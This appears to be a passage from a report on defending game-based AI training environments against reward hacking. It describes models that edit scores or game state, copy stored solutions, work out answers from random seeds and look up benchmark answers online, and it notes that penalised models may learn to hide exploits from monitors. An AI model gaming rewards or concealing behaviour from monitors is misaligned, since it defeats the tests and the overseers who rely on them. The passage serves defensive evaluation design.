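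The simulator needs a program that can recognise hacks. It couldn't have predicted the decline in CogEvol's games because the developers had no test of play at the time. It predicts when hacking will become common, but it doesn't remove the loophole.

### Repairs for a game environment

Keeping the game's state and scoring on a separate server stops the model from editing either. GameSmith's fixed reward code gives similar protection when a model writes the game. Restricting access removed most of the cheating in the Reward Hacking Benchmark, but it doesn't prevent exploits that use legal moves, such as repeatedly damaging the same StarCraft shield.

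The trainer can also recompute the result by replaying the recorded moves from the same seed in a clean copy of the engine. If the two results differ, something has altered the score or the game. A record of who made each move would also have shown that StarCraft's own AI was doing the fighting. But a replay repeats any bug in the rules, so it can't replace a second implementation of them.

Removing stored solutions stops the model from copying them, but only if the designer finds them all. In a generated game, the random seed can also be a stored solution. In Wordle, for example, a model with the seed and the code can work out the hidden word. The model may also find answers online. The US standards agency NIST reports that another evaluator, Scale AI, caught models looking up benchmark answers during tests. Blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosted many of the benchmarks, reduced the models'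 performance by about 15%.

For a model that writes games, the reward should test play as well as appearance. *CogEvol*'s browser test catches games that don't start or respond, but it would pass a game that responds to every click and then announces the wrong winner. It also skips controls it can't operate, such as cards that must be dragged to the right place. An AI agent could test more of the game, but the developers estimate this would take at least five minutes per page, too slow for scoring every page in training. GameSmith's rule tests would catch some of the errors the browser test misses.

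Finally, someone should read a sample of episodes, because people can notice exploits that no program was built to detect. Episodes with high rewards are the best place to start. In the early Maco-RL run, ten random CodeWorld attempts would have had a 73% chance of including a copied solution, compared with more than 99% for ten rewarded attempts. Rare exploits are easy to miss. If 1% of episodes contain one, a reader who checks 50 has only a 39% chance of seeing it. When readers find an exploit, repairing the environment is safer than penalising the model whenever a monitor catches it, because a penalised model may learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it.
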